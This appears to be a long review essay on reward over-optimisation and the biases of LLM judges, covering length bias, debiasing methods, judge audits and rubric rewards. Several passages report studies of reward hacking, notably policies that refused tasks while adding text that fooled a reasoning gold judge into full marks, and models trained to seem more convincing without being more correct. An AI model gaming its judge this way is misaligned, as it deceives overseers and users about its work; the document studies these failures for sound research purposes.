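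Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then found that it also held for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely improved on chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that policy, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early requires knowing where the gold score peaks. The training score keeps rising past that point, so a developer would need fresh expert judgements during training to find it.

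Later work found similar curves with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted those results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the theory. Its formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

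None of these curves is based on human verdicts on full-length reports. A gold judge can also share the weaknesses of the smaller judges that learned from it. If a policy exploits a shared weakness, both scores rise and the result looks like an improvement.

### How much of the gain is length?

The curves show that the gold score eventually falls, but not what the policy has learned to do. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write three kinds of short answers, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO.

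To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. The average gain within groups, divided by the total gain, is the share that length does not explain. They also trained policies with a reward based only on length, which rose as an answer approached a target of 120 to 250 tokens. The win rates in the table are against the policy before reinforcement learning, as judged by language models instead of human raters.

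| Answers, and source of preferences | Mean tokens, before → after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations, synthetic | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On general questions, almost all of the increase in reward came from writing more, and only about 2% remained when answers of similar length were compared. That figure is rough because few answers after training were as short as those before it. When a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, this share was 15%. Grouping answers by length also attributes to length the effects of anything that accompanies it, including completeness. On technical questions, the original answers were already close to the length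 limit, so the policy had less to gain by extending them.

On general questions, answers from the policy rewarded only for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the original policy averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The simulated raters were therefore responding to more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original policy ruled out pointless repetition, so the policy reached its target length by being more descriptive. In their experiment, the learned reward did little better than a reward for length alone, which is a serious criticism of the reward model even if some of the extra words were useful.

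A test of the reward models supports that criticism. The model for general questions picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time. After the researchers balanced its training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, its accuracy fell to 52.6%. It had apparently learned little apart from length. The model for technical questions fell from 70% to 61.9%, so it had apparently learned more besides length. A reward model for research reports has far more text to assess, and it could depend on length more or less than these did.

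### Essays that improved only for their editor

Optimisation can happen without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model act as both judge and author, starting from 23 college application essays by real applicants. As judge, it scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. As author, it rewrote the essay using that advice. The process ran for five rounds.

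The judge, the author and the human raters all had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall score. The 23 raters had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three of them scored each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay in the same series. A second LLM judge, using the same model, scored each version separately without seeing the earlier rounds.

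With GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the humans' and stayed high, while the humans' scores fell in the last round. The humans agreed with the judge that the essays kept improving only in grammar and punctuation. Their scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after the first rewrite or later declined.

When the judge read each version without the conversation history, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap therefore depended on the conversation as well as the model, and a developer could easily have detected the inflation by having the same model score the essay again without the history.

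Pan and colleagues think the judge and author exploited the same misreadings of the rubric. They varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The gap was clear when both saw the same number and larger when both saw three rather than one, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. This fits their explanation better than the simpler idea that a judge expects an essay to improve after its advice, since there was no clear gap when the judge saw more history than the author. With only 23 essays per setting, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate gap.

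GPT-4 inflated its scores less. Human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds and then rose. Two models are too few to establish that more capable models avoid the problem, and newer, stronger judges have failed in more extreme ways.

### Policies that deceived a gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is safer to train against. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with visible reasoning. It scored answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models.

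The researchers trained two kinds of judge. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and score, then underwent reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the score. Both kinds imitated the gold judge well. Krippendorff's alpha with the gold judge was 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 0.89 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

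These judges then provided the rewards for training three small models with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps and with eight answers per prompt. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, roughly a fifth of the length of a typical research report.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the highest possible score from their own judge. Their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then collapsed, much as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but did not prevent it. Neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting policy or giving the judge a rubric for each instruction.

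When models were trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from the gold judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the gold score alone, the training was a success, with no sign of over-optimisation.

In all 100 answers that the researchers inspected, the Llama-3.1-8B policy declined the task and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. For example, when the user requested an essay of at least 350 words on personal habits, the policy wrote no essay and the gold judge gave it a 9. The gold judge's instructions already included rules against such tricks, because the researchers had seen similar ones in early trials. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still missed it.

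The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) but below o3 (92.4%). The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, learned related tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The two policies built on Qwen models did worse on the benchmark than the first Llama policy, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

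Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that policies trained against reasoning judges get higher scores from the gold judge than those trained against non-reasoning judges. This does not make reasoning judges better guides to quality, because both kinds led to reward hacking, and the gold judge detected it only in policies trained against non-reasoning judges.

A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning. The non-reasoning judges probably had flaws that the gold judge did not share and could therefore detect. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, agreement with the gold judge was still 0.85 to 0.86, but the policies trained against them scored badly with it. GPT-4.1's failure shows that other models share at least some of the blind spots.

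Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers therefore predicted training results poorly. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the largest non-reasoning judge did, yet the gold scores of the policies trained against them moved in opposite directions. A test set contains texts that ordinary models wrote, so agreement on it is weak evidence of how a judge will score the unusual texts that a policy can learn to produce in a thousand training steps.

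The gold judge is an LLM, and no people rated the answers. Human ratings were hardly necessary here, because a refusal is easy to tell from an essay. A 10,000-token report gives a policy more room for subtler manipulation, such as praising its own thoroughness in the middle of a real answer, which a quick reading might miss. It is uncertain whether policies would learn to do this under a judge of full reports, because the experiment never allowed texts that long.

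### When a model judges its own answers

Liu and colleagues found an exploit that a reader can easily spot. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied a failure that is harder to spot, where the answers look normal but are wrong. The tasks were mostly school mathematics problems with short answers, so a program could check them. A model wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without a reference answer. It then trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other.

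After two rounds of training for the judge's approval, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers had stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen, so the cause was the reward rather than the training method. The wrong answers that the judge newly accepted were shorter on average, so a bias towards longer answers cannot explain the result.

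Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer briefly without working through the problem, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because the acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%. When the model could work through the problem, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 percentage points. The risk of rewarding wrong answers is greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

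Other judges were also easier to fool after the training. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers before the training and 57% after it, and a Gemma judge's rate rose from 76% to 92%. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Training against this panel raised its acceptance of wrong answers to 73%. When a Gemma model was both the trained model and the judge, the acceptance rate became inflated in three of five runs.

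Selection alone produced a similar result on programming problems. When a model picked the best of 16 programs by its own judgement, the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the model's acceptance rate and that share grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. Almost all of the selection seems to have acted on the bias and error terms of the first formula rather than on quality.

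When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing cut this to 1.2%, even though it could see the answer it was judging throughout. Zhou concludes that seeing a plausible answer anchors the judge. The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem and answers that either match or don't. A judge of research reports could write its own conclusion first, but a different conclusion would not prove the report wrong. Zhou leaves open-ended texts to future work.

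### Can training mislead human readers?

Human raters can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied standard RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote programs. After training, people found the model's output more convincing, although its performance on the tasks had not improved.

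Researchers who had planned to build on this work examined its code and published a critique. The code for the question task cut each story to 482 tokens before showing it to the policy. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to settle the question. The reward model did not see the story. Under these conditions, a policy cannot learn to answer correctly, so persuasion is almost the only way to raise its reward. When the critics reran the original code, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

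The critics then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking also disappeared when they kept the new model and prompts but truncated the stories again, though accuracy then stayed close to chance. Missing text explains why the policy failed to learn, but the critics did not show that it was the sole cause of the hacking. They reran only one version of the question task and did not repeat the human study.

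Wen and colleagues replied that the weak reward was intentional, because a reward model without the story stands in for people who don't have time to check a long source for every answer. They added that they had never prompted the policy to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, and that training software commonly truncates long inputs.

The reply is stronger for the reward model than for the policy. Experts who compare two research reports quickly cannot check most of the sources, and a reward based on their verdicts would have a similar weakness. But a system that writes research reports can read its sources, so it can improve honestly, which the original policy mostly could not. The experiment shows that training can produce persuasive errors when both the writer and the judge lack the evidence, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens when the writer can read the sources.

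### When preference rewards helped

Optimising against an imperfect judge can also improve answers. In Gao and colleagues' work, gold scores rose before they fell, and the critics' corrected version of the story task made the policy much more accurate. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, offers evidence from human ratings of longer answers.

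A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained with GRPO on requests for explanations, stories, summaries and other texts. One reward came from GRM-llama-3B, a general reward model trained on preference pairs, which scores an answer from only the request and the answer itself. Another came from PrefBERT, a much smaller model trained on quality ratings, which compares each answer with a reference. GPT-4 and human annotators rated the results from 1 to 5.

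| Model | Mean words | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Humans gave 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 195 | 3.20 | 3.21 | 38% |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 258 | 3.31 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Trained with GRM-llama-3B | 711 | 3.41 | 2.55 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, for comparison | 220 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 57% |

Training against PrefBERT raised the small model's human ratings part of the way to those of a model with 24 times as many parameters. Training against the general reward model made its answers more than three times as long, and GPT-4 rated them higher but people rated them lower. When users requested fewer than 100 words, the resulting model typically wrote about 700. Some answers were cut off at the 1,024-token limit, which probably lowered their human ratings.

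The human results are less reliable than they appear in the table. The paper is an unfinished draft, and PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 cannot be an average of its ratings on the three collections of prompts (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), because it is lower than all of them. Its overall 51% is also lower than its percentages on all three collections. If the ratings for the collections are right, the real improvement was larger. The sample may also be smaller than the planned 450 prompts, because most of the percentages are multiples of 5 or 2.5, as they would be with 20 or 40 prompts per collection. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), a more finished version of the study, repeats the overall figures for PrefBERT and also attributes the general model's rising rewards mainly to length.

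The two reward models differ in size, training data and access to a reference, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference mattered. The reference probably helped PrefBERT recognise when an answer was too long, because it was a suitable length itself. Most research questions have no reference report, and commissioning one for every training prompt would bring back much of the cost that automatic judging is meant to avoid.

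## Can the biases be removed from a judge?

Position bias is the easiest to correct, because the developer chooses the order and can have the judge compare each pair both ways. Suppose a judge would prefer report A to report B by d if order had no effect, and it adds a bonus of p to whichever report comes first. Its measured preference for A is d + p when A comes first and d − p when B does, so the average is d. Averaging doubles the number of judgements and assumes the bonus is the same in both orders. If the judge gives only a verdict, a pair counts as a tie when the verdict reverses with the order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its verdict on 62% of the creative-writing pairs in LongJudgeBench, so this method would leave most of those pairs undecided.

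Swapping the order doesn't correct the preference for longer answers that Soumik found in three of five judges, because a padded report is equally long in either position.

### Penalties, balanced data and separate outputs

Researchers have known for years that reward models favour length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted a standard reward model's scores for 4,000 answers and found a strong correlation with length. The simplest correction is a length penalty, which Lamparth and colleagues write as

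corrected reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, the length penalty subtracts 8 points for every 100 extra tokens, whether they contain padding or evidence. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used scored the better of two answers 9.15 points above the worse one on average. About 114 extra tokens would cancel that lead, and a report with 1,000 extra tokens would lose 80 points. A penalty tuned on short answers would therefore outweigh every other difference between two reports.

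Singhal and colleagues also tried balancing the training data by length, but their reward model for general questions was then barely better than chance. Balancing may not remove the bias either. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard reward model on data that it describes as having no explicit preference for length, and the model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length. Some of that correlation could be legitimate if the longer test answers were better.

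Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced ODIN, a reward model with two outputs, in 2024. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, while the two together must predict the raters' choices. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other one. But if fuller reports are both longer and better, discarding the length output may also discard some of the credit for their content.

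*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also changes the reward model's training, adding a term that discourages its scores from depending on length. In its tests, this worked better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Strengthening the term made the reward model rank short answers higher. The paper counts this as reduced bias, but overcorrection would also raise the ranking of short answers.

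### When the correction goes too far

Removing all correlation between reward and length may not be the right goal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often prefer thorough explanations to brief, vague ones and sometimes explicitly ask for more detail. A reward model that ignores length entirely could underrate the detailed answers these people want.

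Some reward models have been overcorrected for length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a significant length bias in every reward model it tested, toward long answers in some and short answers in others. Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and these models could prefer a concise wrong answer to a correct one. The paper's remedy is to find a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long correct answers from short correct answers to the same question, and cancel its effect on the score. This reduced the preference for concise wrong answers without lowering accuracy, and reduced an older model's preference for long answers.

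A correction for length bias can also remove the correlation between length and score across all answers but leave a bias within each question. Suppose one question has a 100-word answer that scores 6 and a 200-word answer that scores 5, and another has a 300-word answer that scores 6.5 and a 400-word answer that scores 5.5. Length and score are uncorrelated across the four answers, but the shorter answer scores higher on both questions. Best-of-n sampling and GRPO compare only answers to the same question, so they would favour short answers.

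Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in a published method that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. They retested the method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval's prompts, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models ended up favouring shorter ones, and three of the four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four newest did so more than before.

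They also retested the method from *One Bias After Another*, which three of them had helped to develop. The method improved results for four of the five reward models when they selected the best of several answers. Across both methods, results on AlpacaEval fell below the uncorrected level in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 percentage points in one case. Correction therefore makes selection worse in some settings, but these results don't show that it usually does.

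### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues call a broader version of this problem reward bias substitution. A reward model relies on several features that accompany quality without being part of it, such as length, a confident tone and agreement with the user. Correcting for one leaves the others in the reward, and the policy can still exploit them.

Their proof uses a simple model in which the policy's texts follow bell curves. Suppose the judge's score is the sum of a text's length, confidence and quality. As is usual in RLHF, training has a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. Removing length from the score then changes the results of training as follows:

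change in average confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

change in average quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

The covariance is positive when two features tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The table sets β to 1 and uses the four cases in the proof, with 0.1 standing in for a small positive number.

| Covariance with confidence | Covariance with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
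|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The judge and the correction are the same in every row, and only the starting policy differs. A benchmark of fixed texts would give the same result in all four cases, even if it included each text's true quality. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that no score on a fixed set of texts can certify a correction.

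The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also applies only when the benchmark's texts differ from the starting policy's. A developer who knows β and tests the judge on the starting policy's own texts can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to the texts that training will favour. The estimate becomes unreliable if training leads to texts that the starting policy rarely writes, as happened when Liu and colleagues' policy learned to deceive its judge.

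"Substitution" is also a misleading name for the third row, where confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues use the term for any change in another irrelevant feature, whether it rises or falls. In this model, confidence rises only if it covaries negatively with length. That could happen if cautious qualifications make answers longer, so that shortening the answers also makes them sound more certain.

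### What a length penalty did in training

To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, with length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8. They repeated each setting four times. The table compares λ = 0 (no penalty) with λ = 8.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
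| Mean confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last measure is the probability that the model states more confidence in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its confidence is uninformative. The experiment detected no change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions or in the model's tendency to give in to the user. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

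The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The penalty may have been strong enough to outweigh the reward for quality, or it may have discouraged the model from working through a question before answering. Penalising length and confidence together would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered, the search for confident phrasing probably caused the drop.

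Length may also be linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although it did not measurably do so in the training experiment.

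Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference-based rewards, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, though the evidence for two of them came from the new retests. Twelve others reported better results from the optimised policy but did not track the other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's quality improved.

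All of this concerns short answers. A policy trained to write reports under a length penalty could cut qualifications, evidence or whole subtopics, and no experiment has shown which it would cut first.

### Panels of different judges

Combining several judges reduces the errors that they do not share. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors correlate at ρ, the error of an average of k judges has variance

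σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, averaging three judges' scores reduces the variance to 67% of a single judge's, and averaging 14 reduces it to 54%. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 50%. Averaging does not reduce a shared preference for longer reports at all, because every judge's score includes it.

*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, found that 14 LLM judges shared a bias towards accepting feedback. They recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but accepted invalid feedback too often. A majority vote doesn't remove this bias because the judges share it. The researchers also tried a minority veto, which rejects the feedback if a few judges reject it.

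Measuring a judge's error rates makes it possible to correct its estimate of how many texts are good. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of good texts and 50% of bad ones, and accepts 82.2% of a new system's texts. The share of good texts is then (0.822 − 0.50) / (0.96 − 0.50), or 70%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a regression built on this idea, calibrated with five human-labelled datasets, had a maximum error of 1.2 percentage points, half that of the best 14-model panel. This method corrects a system's average score, which is useful for a leaderboard, but it cannot correct the reward for a single report because it does not identify which texts the judge wrongly accepted.

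A panel should at least include models from different developers. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine LLM judges with expert annotations on more than 5,000 answers, to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models, so two related judges could raise each other's scores. The panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges discussed earlier still accepted more wrong mathematics answers after training, so mixing model families is not a complete defence.

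### Judges trained to ignore irrelevant cues

Zhou and colleagues trained judges against 12 biases at once, including length, formatting, assertiveness, flattery, references to authority, the order of the answers and claims about what most people prefer. Their test, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs of answers that people have compared. For the seven stylistic biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, removing the biasing feature from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model discards pairs in which the rewriting seems to have changed which answer is better. Two PhD students checked a sample of 100 rewritten pairs and judged that the better answer was still better in 97.

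Bias sensitivity is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Among judges not trained to reduce bias, it ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained for judging.

To extend the training data, GPT-4o wrote answers that contained subtle errors but prominently displayed one of the irrelevant features. Judges that reason in writing received a reward for still choosing the better answer. Reward models learned to score the better answer above both the original worse answer and the new ones. The table compares judges built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with the extra data to judges trained the same way without it. JudgeBench and RM-Bench are general tests of judging.

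| Judge and training data | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge, ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
| Reasoning judge, with extra data | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Reward model, ordinary | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| Reward model, with extra data | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% | 71.3% |

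Sensitivity fell by roughly half or more, but scores on JudgeBench also fell by about 4 percentage points. Results on the other general tests were mixed. When the extra data made up half of the reasoning judge's training pairs instead of a fifth, its sensitivity was no lower and its agreement on RMB, another general test, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

Both retrained judges were more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, which suggests that the training may have overcorrected. Rewriting may have made the pairs easier, but a judge would also do better on them if it had learned to treat confident phrasing or neat formatting as a sign of a bad answer. That rule works in the training data, where the prominent feature always accompanies an error, and on the stylistic test pairs, where the worse answer always has the feature. Bias sensitivity cannot detect such a reversed preference,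 so the test also needs pairs in which the better answer is longer, better formatted or more assertive.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) addresses this weakness through its training data. A misleading cue, such as a claim about the majority's opinion, supports the right answer as often as the wrong one, so a model cannot earn more reward by always following or always opposing the cue. The paper also argues that ordinary supervised training teaches surface patterns and transfers poorly to new kinds of bias.

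Zhou and colleagues trained and tested their judges on the same 12 biases, so the gains may not extend to a bias absent from training. A fair test would leave one bias, such as flattery, out of training and measure whether the judge's sensitivity to it still falls. This matters because a policy trained on the judge's scores can learn to exploit its remaining weaknesses.

### How to audit a judge

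A matched-pair audit changes one feature of a text and checks whether the verdict changes. This reveals problems that accuracy alone does not show. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, two reward models built on Llama 3.1 had almost the same accuracy on the original pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%, but their bias sensitivities were 23.3% and 11.4%.

The audit should count changes in both directions. After the alterations, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on only 118, so the added features clearly misled it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291. Much of its sensitivity may therefore be instability or a side effect of the rewriting rather than bias.

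Repeated runs on the same text measure a judge's instability directly. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends them in its October 2026 guidance on auditing LLM judges. According to the guidance, large swings in a judge's scores suggest that the scoring instructions are too ambiguous. Google also recommends measuring the judge's agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, and running at least two different models on each text. Agreement between repeated runs or between models is not enough to show that a judge is unbiased, since a judge can overrate padding every time and a second model can make the same mistake.

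*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes another check for judges that score several criteria before giving an overall verdict. The check measures how much of the variation in the verdicts can be explained by the criteria scores. If a large share is unexplained, the judge is departing from its own criteria, perhaps because of style or length.

With more expert labels, the audit can find smaller problems. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests 30 to 50 examples with human ratings. If a judge agrees with experts on 70% of 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%, which is narrow enough to catch a useless judge but too wide to compare two reasonable ones. With 400 pairs, the interval narrows to about 66% to 74%.

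The number of experts per text also matters. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations based on ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness. About 1,000 ratings could be enough to compare models reliably if researchers balanced the number of examples against the number of raters per example. Measuring agreement with the majority required many examples with a few raters each, while capturing the range of opinion generally required more than ten raters per example.

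If the judge will supply a training reward, testing it on fixed texts is not enough. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected judge in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. For research reports, expert judgment would have to replace the correctness check. A developer could have a policy write 16 reports per query, select one with the original judge and one with the corrected judge, and ask experts to compare the two without knowing which judge chose which. If the experts don't prefer the corrected judge's choices, the lower correlation between its scores and length is not a reason to train on those scores.

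## Do rubrics and claim checks give a better reward?

Even after a developer corrects a judge's bias towards length or flattery, the question of how good a text is overall is still vague. A rubric breaks it into smaller questions, and the weighted average of their scores becomes the reward.

### A full score for a poor report

Suppose a user asks for a report on whether standing desks reduce back pain, and the rubric has four yes-or-no criteria. The criteria and both reports are invented.

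| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whether trials found less back pain | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites at least three studies | 3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions a limitation of the evidence | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives practical advice | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.75** |

Report A cites three tiny studies of people with healthy backs, says more research would be useful and advises everyone to buy a desk. Its other 3,000 words cover the history of office furniture. Report B cites the only two large trials, explains why their results differed and advises readers to borrow a desk before buying one.

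The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric counts studies whether or not they are relevant and has no penalty for misleading or useless material. The developer could add "contains no misleading claims", but scoring that criterion means checking every claim, which is nearly as hard as judging the whole report. Asking experts for a complete list of criteria may not help much either, since experts' stated criteria did little to help Lin and colleagues' model predict the experts' scores.

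### Judging a summary clause by clause

Smaller questions can still make scores more consistent. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LONGEVAL* with human raters and 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words. The raters judged faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary says. Three raters scored each summary as a whole, and three marked every clause as faithful or not. The clause-level score is the share of clauses marked faithful.

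On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. For a third set, in which the models could not copy long phrases from the articles, it fell from 11.7 to 9.3. Marking a random half of the clauses gave almost the same ranking of the summaries as marking all of them, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89.

Averaging over many clauses reduces the spread of raters' scores even when the raters disagree about which clauses are wrong. If a summary had 20 clauses and each rater marked clauses as unfaithful at random, with a 10% chance for each, their scores would have a standard deviation of only about 7 points. Averaging is useful because careless mistakes on single clauses partly cancel, but a small spread doesn't show that the raters found the same errors. Faithfulness is also an unusually narrow question, because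 raters can check the text against a source. The copy-editors barely agreed on vaguer flaws such as unsuitable tone.

### Training on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training on rubric rewards with training on a general quality judgement. Language models wrote a rubric for each question, usually from a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The most heavily weighted criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such questions with GRPO, and GPT-4o-mini scored its answers.

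The best rubric method beat a general score from 1 to 10 by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as a 31% gain. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

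| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| General score | 23.9% |
| General score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference added 12. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the rubric before giving one overall score from 1 to 10. This method did better overall than the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues consider easier to interpret but brittle. The rubric therefore worked better as guidance for a general judgement than as a replacement for one.

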